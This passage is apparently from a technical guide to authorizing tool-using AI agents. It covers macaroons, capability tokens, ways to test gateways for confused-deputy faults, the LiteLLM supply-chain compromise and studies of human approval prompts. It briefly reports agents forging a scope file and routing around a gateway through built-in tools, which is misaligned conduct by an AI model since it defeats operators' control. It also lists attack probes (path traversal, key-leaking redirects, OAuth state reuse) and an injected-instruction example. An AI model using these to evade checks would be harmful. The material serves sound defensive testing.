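Suppose the shop's support system accepts macaroons. It has a secret key K and creates a macaroon with a random identifier N. The signature uses HMAC, the keyed hash that SCRAM logins also use:

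S₀ = HMAC(K, N).

The launcher for Maya's agent receives this macaroon and adds two restrictions. Each time, it uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

S₁ = HMAC(S₀, "payment = 8841")

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, "amount ≤ 40").

The launcher gives the agent's harness the identifier, the two restrictions and S₂. Removing the limit on the amount would require S₁, which nobody can practically compute from S₂. When the gateway forwards a refund request with the macaroon, the support system recalculates the chain from K and checks that the request meets both restrictions. The support system therefore rejects a request for payment 8814 even if the gateway has no rule about payment numbers.

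| | ScopeGate | AGENTCAP | Macaroon for payment 8841 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the choice of payment | A list of permitted values | A rule about where the number came from | A restriction added before the run |
| What checks the limit | Code in front of the tool | The policy engine | The support system |
| What the support system relies on | The mediator's standing access | The mediator's standing access | The macaroon |
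| What happens if nobody limits the payment number | The agent can name any payment | The agent can name any payment | The agent can name any payment |

The last row applies to all three because a macaroon that authorizes every payment is still valid. The launcher must also keep the original macaroon away from the agent.

Birgisson and colleagues compare macaroons with two common alternatives, in which an intermediary either forwards each request itself, as a gateway does, or asks the service to issue a more limited credential. An intermediary with a macaroon can add restrictions to it instead, which avoids both the forwarding and the extra request. A restriction can require proof from another service, for instance that the user is still logged in.

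A macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its restrictions. Only a party with K can verify one, and if the shop gave the gateway K to verify macaroons, the gateway could also create them. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) avoids sharing a secret key by using Biscuit, a token format with public-key signatures. Anyone with the public key can verify a Biscuit token, and each holder can narrow its permissions. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verification takes less than a millisecond even after five delegations.

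This works only if the service accepts macaroons. If a payment processor accepts only an ordinary key, the shop must put a small program in front of it to check the macaroon and use the key. That program again has standing access, although it can be much simpler than a gateway for many tools.

### Capabilities as variables in the agent's program

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes a short Scala program instead of sending separate tool calls. Capabilities are variables in the program, and the compiler records which of them each function can use. If the program breaks the rules, the compiler rejects it before any of it runs. The agent can use only a subset of Scala that excludes features that would let a program forge a capability or hide its use of one.

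TACIT can prevent some leaks that a check on individual calls would miss. It wraps the contents of a secret file in a special type. The agent's program can apply a function to those contents only if the function has no capabilities, so the function can't send them over the network or write them to an ordinary file. The program can still have a trusted local model summarize the file, but the summary stays wrapped and the agent never sees it. ScopeGate checks each call separately, so it might approve reading the file and then approve an email that contains its contents.

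Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, testing both injected instructions and direct requests from users for secrets. Neither model leaked a secret with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Writing programs instead of making ordinary tool calls didn't make the agents noticeably worse at their work. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher on a customer-service benchmark, while MiniMax M2.5 scored 41.7% instead of 43.3% on a coding benchmark.

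The compiler enforces only the distinctions that an interface expresses. In the customer-service benchmark, the function that cancels a flight takes the reservation number as ordinary text, so a program with another customer's number would still compile, and the airline's own checks would have to catch it. To rule out that confused deputy, the designer would have to supply a variable for one reservation, with cancellation as an operation on it. With the same design, Maya's agent could write `payment.refund(12)`, because the launcher has already tied `payment` to 8841, and its program would have no variable for 8814.

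The operator also has to trust the compiler and a library of about 1,000 lines that performs the real operations. If the agent's program starts another program, such as a build tool, the compiler's guarantees don't cover the second program, so Odersky and colleagues also recommend a strict list of permitted commands and a sandbox.

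## Testing whether a mediator can be confused

An operator can test a mediator directly, without waiting for an agent to go wrong. The test has four steps:

1. Write down each effect the agent must not obtain.
2. Assume that an attacker fully controls the agent.
3. Send requests straight to the mediator.
4. Judge the result by the mediator's and the service's logs, never by what the agent says.

For the shop's gateway, the list of forbidden effects follows from Maya's grant, which covers files in /projects/checkout, issues in the checkout repository and up to $40 of payment 8841. The list could include a refund of payment 8814, a $41 refund of payment 8841, a new issue in docs and the contents of a payroll file. The tester must be able to observe each effect. "Misuse of payments" is too vague, because the tester couldn't determine from the logs whether it had happened.

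Under Baig and colleagues' definition of full control, the attacker chooses every tool call and argument, sends raw web requests with forged headers, holds a valid credential with limited rights, and reads everything the server returns. The attacker can't forge signatures, obtain the database password or run code on the server. If the agent has a shell, the tester needs one too, since some agents in the hotel experiment used theirs to forge the scope file.

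A short script should send the requests, because a language model might decline to make the harmful call and the mediator would then look safe without having been tested. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a test suite with a worse problem. Of its 43 injected instructions, 39 never reached the agent, but the suite still counted them as attacks.

The logs need to record arguments as well as tool names. The suite that Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's target tool, even if the user's own task required that tool. Scoring 258 attack runs this way gave a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 1.2% when the same runs were scored by their arguments.

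The service's log can also show effects that are missing from the gateway's log. If the payment processor records a refund and the gateway has no matching entry, the request took another route.

### Controls for a refused request

A broken gateway refuses everything, so a refusal alone proves little. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, deal with this by running three checks on each tool server. They plant a file of fake credentials outside the area the server should reach, and then confirm that:

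- the attack returns the fake credentials when no sandbox confines the server;
- an ordinary request succeeds inside the sandbox;
- the same attack fails inside the sandbox.

Running the attack without the sandbox shows that the request is well formed and would do harm if nothing stopped it. The tester also sends an ordinary request to the sandboxed server to check that the sandbox hasn't broken it. Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 faults this way. If a mediator has a built-in check, the tester can run the attack against a test copy with that check turned off.

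Some attacks need more than one call. Anthropic's Git server let a caller stage a file from outside the repository (mark it for the next commit), but the file's contents appeared only when a later call retrieved the staged changes. A write may not show up in any reply. In another server, a project name supplied by the caller became part of a storage path, and Huang and colleagues confirmed the fault by finding a marker file outside the storage directory.

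The test code can be wrong too. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of one of their checks recorded the same verdict whatever the database returned, so it could never fail. A tester can catch this kind of mistake by breaking a copy of the mediator and confirming that the test reports a failure.

### The Corvic evaluation

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their own company, Corvic AI. The vault is a credential-injecting proxy for code that an agent runs. Each connector in the vault is a stored record of a service's address and key. The code receives only the connector's name, and the vault adds the key to requests for that address.

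Each of the two experiments used one connector:

| | FRED, an economic data service | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code looked for a key | Environment variables, 12 common credential paths and mounted secrets | Environment variables and the headers of its own request |
| Authorized call | A request to FRED | A request for the account's details |
| Echo services, which send back the request they receive | Three | Two |
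| Unrelated services | Two | One |
| Cloud addresses that issue credentials | Amazon's and Google's | None |

The researchers set an expected result for each probe in advance. The positive control was an authorized call to GitHub, which had to succeed. GitHub returned the account's details although the code had supplied no key. The negative controls were calls to echo services and unrelated services. The echoed requests contained no key, and OpenAI's API, one of the unrelated services, replied that authentication was missing even while the GitHub connector was attached. Without the successful GitHub call, those results could have come from a vault that never added a key to any request.

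All 16 security probes passed, but the FRED connector didn't work because it put the key in the Authorization header instead of the query string. The researchers scored working connections separately from security, so this failure didn't affect the vault's security result. But it left the FRED experiment without a working positive control, so its clean echoes are weaker evidence than those from the GitHub experiment.

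These probes tested whether the code could obtain the key or send it to the wrong place, but not whether the code could use the key at GitHub for something outside its grant, which is the confused deputy problem. Trying to read a private test repository outside the grant would have tested that without changing anything.

The researchers also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5:

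| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A key reaches the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| The agent's code finds a key | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or errors reveal a key | 16 | 8 |
| Someone configures a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

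The scores are the authors' judgements about their own product, not measurements. The small improvement for over-privileged connectors, from 20 to 15, is still plausible, because a token that can write to forty repositories can still write to all of them when it is stored in a vault.

The evaluation left out redirects, changing DNS answers, capture of OAuth refresh tokens, MCP session state, browser tools and hostile services at a configured address. Nor did the researchers repeat their trials or test the vault under simultaneous requests. They did not verify several internal properties:

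- how the vault encrypts and stores keys;
- how it separates customers and limits administrators;
- whether its logs are complete;
- whether it deletes and replaces keys as promised.

They searched for keys by typical patterns, which can miss keys in unusual formats. A tester who stores a known dummy key can instead search for its exact value and common encodings.

### Probes for each kind of mediator

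The tester should run these probes on a test copy with dummy keys and accounts, and reset it after each probe. To test a file broker limited to /data/work, the tester puts a marker file containing a random string in /data/work-private.

| File broker probe | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Request the marker by its full path, then with `..` segments | The random string appears in a reply |
| Request a link in /data/work that leads to the marker | The random string appears in a reply |
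| Keep replacing a directory with a link while requesting a file in it | The random string appears in even one reply |
| Write through a link to a missing file outside /data/work | A new file appears outside /data/work |

The probes for a credential proxy need a web server that the tester controls, so that its log can show what the proxy sent.

| Credential proxy probe | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
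| Send the placeholder to a host with no rule | The dummy key appears in that host's log |
| Put the placeholder in the text of an issue | The published issue contains the dummy key |
| Make a permitted host redirect to the tester's server | The dummy key appears in the server's log |
| Change a permitted host's DNS answer to a private address | A test server at that address records a connection |
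| Request an operation outside the grant on the correct host | The service's log shows that the operation succeeded |

Testing an OAuth gateway requires two browsers and two registered clients. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, a state value must work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

| OAuth gateway probe | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Approve one client, then start a login for the other | The gateway issues a code without showing its own consent page |
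| Change one character of the redirect address | The gateway accepts the changed address |
| Approve in one browser and open the resulting link in the other | The second browser completes the login |
| Use the same state value twice | The gateway accepts it again |
| Present a token issued for another service | A tool runs |

Testing a tool server requires requests with valid arguments that name the wrong object, because badly formed requests test only its input checks. It also requires a second caller, to check whether the server reuses the first caller's authorization. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 6,137 MCP servers and found that 46.4% had missing authorization or reused one caller's authorization for others.

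| Tool server probe | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Refund payment 8814 during a run limited to 8841 | The processor records the refund |
| Log in as Maya, then call a tool from a client that has not logged in | The tool runs |
| As Tom, send a state handle that belongs to Maya | The reply contains Maya's data, or her data changes |
| Put a file path in a page cursor or a resource address | The reply contains the marker file's random string |

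The probe with a file path comes from *Exposed by Design* (2026), which also counts a reply as suspicious if its length differs from that of a normal reply. An error message can also differ in length, so the marker string is a more reliable sign. Some tools read a path only from inside a document, so the tester must build a valid document around it. This was necessary for 6 of the 150 faults in *My Credentials, Please*.

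### What zero failures can show

Suppose a tester draws requests at random and independently, and each has the same probability p of producing a forbidden effect. The probability of seeing no failures in n requests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

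| Random requests with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 17% |
| 48 | About 6% |
| 299 | About 1% |
| 2,995 | About 0.1% |

For more than 30 trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut 3/n.

The sample sizes of 16 and 48 match the Corvic evaluation and ScopeGate's bypass suite, but neither limit applies to them because people chose those probes instead of drawing them at random. A limit from random requests would not carry over to an attacker either, because the rate p depends on how requests are drawn, and an attacker draws them differently from a tester. Suppose a gateway mishandles only the value NaN. It would correctly handle a million refund requests with ordinary amounts, but an attacker who knew about the fault could succeed every time. Repeating a probe adds little when the mediator is deterministic, because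 the same request in the same state gets the same answer.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a related limit for tests of harmful model behaviour. If the scoring rule is fixed and the number of roughly independent trials is capped, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety when the rate of harm is below some threshold, however varied the prompts are. The paper leaves open how much tests that adapt to earlier answers could improve on this.

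Hand-picked probes are still worth running because a single failure proves that the mediator can be confused, and a pass rules out one known mistake in the version tested.

### Showing that no request can succeed

A structural argument covers every request an attacker could try. If the gateway's refund operation takes a capability for payment 8841 and an amount, but no payment number, then no text from the agent can make the gateway refund payment 8814, provided that its code has no other way to issue a refund.

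Baig and colleagues checked the equivalent condition for their hotel service with a program that analyzed the server's source code. Every tool that read tenants' data did so through the module that adds the tenant filter. The result applies only to the version they analyzed, so they recommend running the check continuously. They also tested the filter with no hotels, which returned nothing, and with an unrelated set of hotels, which returned only that set's rows. The unrelated set matters because a server that always returned nothing would pass the test with no hotels.

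Sound code in the mediator is not enough if the agent can reach the service some other way. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) distinguishes the rule that a valid action needs a grant from the claim that every path to the effect requires one. Whether that claim holds depends on the deployment. For example, an agent with a forgotten payment key or access to an administrator's page can bypass the mediator.

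To check for such routes, the tester lists every component that could produce each forbidden effect. *ZeroGate* (2026) suggests looking at retries, alternative credentials, direct calls through a service's programming library, shell commands and background workers. It also warns that running a gateway in observation mode, which logs what it would have refused, can't show that the gateway prevents anything.

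Lists of the paths a mediator must check are easy to get wrong. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway built into an operating system's kernel, reported 123 paths, all covered by the gateway. The author withdrew that claim after a rebuilt test found 59 paths and confirmed coverage of 43. Six known paths through system calls still had no check.

A tester can also try the routes from inside the sandbox. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a test that puts a gate and a tool in a Linux network namespace, an isolated set of network connections, where the only route outside is through the gate. The tool's direct connection failed with "Network is unreachable", while a request through the gate succeeded. The result was the same with five agent frameworks.

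This test covers only network routes. A shared folder or a socket file mounted in the sandbox could also lead to a program with wider access, so the tester has to list and try those separately. A new mount, key or tool can open another route without any change to the gateway's code, so the operator should repeat these checks whenever one is added.

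## Comparing the costs of the designs for one gateway

Suppose the shop's gateway now serves 200 employees, whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day. The gateway opens project files, works with the shop's GitHub repositories and refunds payments. Assume each task takes ten minutes and 20 tool calls, and all the work falls within an eight-hour day. About 208 tasks are then running at any moment.

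In the table, M marks an entry that rests on a measurement of some other system, and J marks a judgement.

| Cost | Standing authority with checks | Acting as the user | Capability passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay per call | Up to 0.03 ms for a local check (M) | A network request whenever a user's token expires (J) | About 0.15 ms to issue and verify a token (M) |
| Legitimate tasks refused | 3 to 7 in 100 (M) | Almost none (J) | Tasks that need something nobody granted; share unknown (J) |
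| Policy to write and maintain | A rule for every operation and every argument that matters (J) | Few new rules, but each employee's rights must be correct at every service (J) | A rule for what each type of task receives (J) |
| Changes needed in outside services | None (J) | Accounts or delegated login for all 200 users (J) | None if the gateway checks the capabilities, otherwise a new token format (J) |
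| Revocation | A changed rule applies to the next call (J) | Up to 200 tokens to cancel at each service (J) | The gateway deletes a run's grants, but tokens checked elsewhere may work until they expire (J) |
| Audit | The service's log names only the gateway (J) | The service's log names the employee but not the task (J) | The gateway's log can name the task and the grant (J) |
| What a break-in at the gateway exposes | Everything its keys allow (J) | The stored access of up to 200 users (J) | The grants of about 208 running tasks if the services check capabilities, otherwise everything the keys allow (J) |

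*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) timed the local check. The token time and the share of refused tasks come from AGENTCAP, which combines a policy check with tokens. The refusals belong in the first column because AGENTCAP's policy conditions, not its tokens, caused them.

Kodathala's gateway reduced the success rate more on a small set of banking tasks, from 100% to 80% without an attack. The entire drop came from blocking one legitimate payment to a new payee, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often the gateway would block legitimate tasks in everyday use. The cause matters more, because a list of known payees blocks every first payment. The shop has less of this problem because a refund goes back to whoever paid.

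Rules can also conflict. A policy with n permissions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider, which is 28 for eight permissions and 435 for thirty. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran an automatic analyzer on a customer-service policy with eight permissions and found that no agent could delete a customer, because the prerequisite for that permission conflicted with another rule.

### Lost tasks and added delay

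If checks lower the success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, the number of tasks lost each day is between

10,000 × 0.03 = 300 and 10,000 × 0.07 = 700.

This assumes that the shop's tasks and policy resemble those in AGENTCAP's test. If an employee needs five minutes to finish each lost task by hand, this adds 25 to 58 hours of work a day.

The delay from token checks is tiny by comparison. At 20 calls per task, the gateway handles 200,000 calls a day. If every call needs a new token, the total delay is

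200,000 × (66.9 + 79.9) microseconds ≈ 29 seconds a day,

or about 3 ms per task. This sum uses median times in place of averages, so the true total could be somewhat higher.

Checks that use the network take longer. Kodathala cites a median of 53 ms for a system that looks up each decision in a cloud registry. That adds almost three hours over 200,000 calls, but only about one second to a task with 20 calls. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) reports that 95% of ordinary requests finished within 15.34 ms with short-lived capabilities, compared with 12.20 ms with OAuth alone. Even if every call took the extra 3.14 ms, the same task would take only 63 ms longer. Prakash measured average model call times of 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, so 20 model calls take at least 20 seconds.

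A builder therefore gains much more from preventing wrong refusals than from speeding up the checks. Delay could matter if the gateway had to assess a task's purpose or the origin of its data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* estimates that such checks may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and warns that an attacker could overload them by triggering many borderline calls.

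### The LiteLLM compromise

A gateway that keeps keys away from agents has to hold those keys itself, which makes it a valuable target. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards requests to many language model providers and holds their keys. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it:

1. The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build system.
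2. Through Trivy they obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the index from which Python developers download packages.
3. On March 24, they uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process.
4. The malicious code searched machines for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

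Version 1.82.8 was especially dangerous because it included a file that runs automatically when Python starts, according to FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the compromise to PyPI. An attacker could therefore steal a machine's secrets even if nobody started the gateway.

The primary reports differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and breaks the period into the time before and after the first report. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of these versions.

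PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned the version of each dependency, so its users were not affected. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that every machine that installed a malicious version exposed all its credentials. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* puts the number of affected corporate identities at 500,000 but gives no source.

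This was theft, not a confused deputy attack, so checking the arguments of each call would not have helped.

Hartman proposes a broker with two parts. One approves or rejects requests but holds no credentials. The other holds the credentials and issues a short-lived token only after it receives a signed approval. An attacker who takes over the first part can approve bad requests but can't copy the credentials. An attacker who takes over the second may be able to use the credentials without any approval. The split is still worthwhile because the part that holds the credentials can be small, with the complicated policy code running elsewhere.

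### Outside services that accept only a broad key

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but only some services support them. PyPI's ordinary tokens are long-lived, so a thief can wait before using one. PyPI also lets several build platforms publish with short-lived tokens, and LiteLLM switched to this method after the attack.

Suppose the shop's payment processor issues just one permanent key, which can refund any payment. A capability for payment 8841 then restricts only the code that calls the processor. That code uses the same key for every refund, so all three designs rely on ambient authority at the last step. The gateway also can't act as Maya, because she has no account with the processor.

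*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar limit in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One agent can call another using its role's permissions, but the platform doesn't narrow those permissions to the user's task.

Besides keeping the key in a small refund program, the shop can ask the processor for a key without permission to send payouts, and for a daily limit on refunds. The limit is useful even if both the gateway and the refund program have bugs.

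### Revoking tokens and replacing keys

Cancelling a capability is easy while the gateway keeps the table of grants, but harder when another service verifies the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares several methods:

- The service can verify tokens offline, which is fast but gives the issuer no quick way to revoke one.
- It can ask a central server about each token, which adds a network request.
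- The issuer can make tokens expire after about five minutes, so agents have to keep renewing them.
- If agents delegate tokens to each other, the service can check every token in the chain, but this takes longer as the chain grows.

If tokens last five minutes, each of the shop's ten-minute tasks would need at least two tokens, or at least 20,000 a day, for each service. A program can renew them without human involvement, but an outage at the issuer would stop all work within five minutes.

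Replacing stolen keys takes more effort if the gateway acts as its users. With standing authority, the shop has only a few keys to replace. If the gateway acts as its users, all 200 may have to sign in to GitHub again. At two minutes each, that would take nearly seven hours in total. Missing even one credential can leave an attacker with access. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), Trivy's maker replaced credentials after finding an earlier leak, but the replacement was incomplete and left the attackers a way in. The shop therefore needs a list of every key, the programs that use it and the steps for replacing it.

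### How carefully people approve calls

Asking an employee to approve doubtful calls could save some tasks from being wrongly refused. At one prompt per task, each employee would see 50 prompts a day.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people on requests that could look harmless. In one example, an agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it built from raw invoices the user had said not to send.

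| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

There were clearly fewer harmful approvals when people were shown more information. The benefit of the final interface over the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. At one prompt per task, the short description would take each employee about 14 minutes a day and the final interface about 28.

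Frequent prompts also make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

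Anthropic published these results to support making its classifier the default. The testers were not protecting their own work, so real users might be more careful. However, reports from real use also show people avoiding prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems caused by agents and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

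Letting employees write standing rules may not help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent that sometimes went beyond its task. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the excess actions. Another group wrote rules in advance, but 114 of their 140 rules only required the agent to ask. This group approved 66.8% of the excess actions that reached them.

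The gateway also shouldn't turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

People seem to review a whole task more carefully than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans because of the approach and not safety, but the difference suggests that the start of a task is a better time to ask for approval.

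### Where the check runs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses one example to show how the outcome of a request depends on where a system checks it. A user asks an agent to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to email salary information to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so.

| Where the check runs | What happens to the email |
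|---|---|
| Next to the model | The check can block it, but may not know that an invitation prompted it |
| Around the email tool | The check can block outside recipients, including any the user chose |
| In a gateway at the email service | The check has to allow all outside emails or none |
| In the software that coordinates the agent, with a record of where text came from | The check can block this email and still allow one the user requested |
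| In the email service | The check can refuse a call that avoided the other checks, but often sees only who holds the credential |

A check near the model can use more information about the task, but an agent can avoid it more easily. In Kodathala's tests with two agent runtimes, when the built-in shell, file and web tools remained on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

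In the shop, the launcher has a record that Maya chose payment 8841. The gateway receives only a payment number, and the processor receives only a key. A capability brings the launcher's information to the gateway, which can then refuse 8814 without working out what Maya wanted. This is the best reason to pass capabilities inside the shop even though the processor doesn't accept them.

### A mixed design for the shop

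For files, the launcher should open the task's directory and pass its descriptor to an opener that serves only that run. This requires no changes to outside services, and the descriptor itself adds only microseconds.

For GitHub, the launcher should first check that the employee may use the repository, so that it can't grant more access than the employee has. It should then combine a one-hour token for that repository with a path rule in the proxy, because each covers a gap in the other.

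For refunds, the employee should select the payment before the task starts, and the launcher should create a capability for that payment with a maximum amount. A separate refund program should hold the processor's key and accept only these capabilities. The program should also keep a running total of refunds for each payment and for the day, because a valid capability doesn't prevent repeated refunds.

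*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends asking the owner to approve each payment again. For ordinary refunds, the shop can treat the employee's selection as the approval. It should ask again only when an agent needs another payment or a larger amount. The prompt should show the customer, the amount and where the request came from. If 4% of tasks need a prompt, each employee will see two a day instead of 50.

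Every grant should expire when its run ends, and the gateway should check its table on each call so that an operator can stop a run early. The survey found nothing that covered expiry or audit in the capability systems it reviewed, so the shop has to add both.

The log should record the employee, run, grant and arguments. In Kodathala's design, each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the hashes, so the shop should regularly copy the latest one to a system that the gateway can't change.

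Finally, the shop should pin the version of every package the gateway uses and wait a few days before installing new releases, with an exception for urgent security fixes. A three-day wait, which PyPI gives as an example, would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions.
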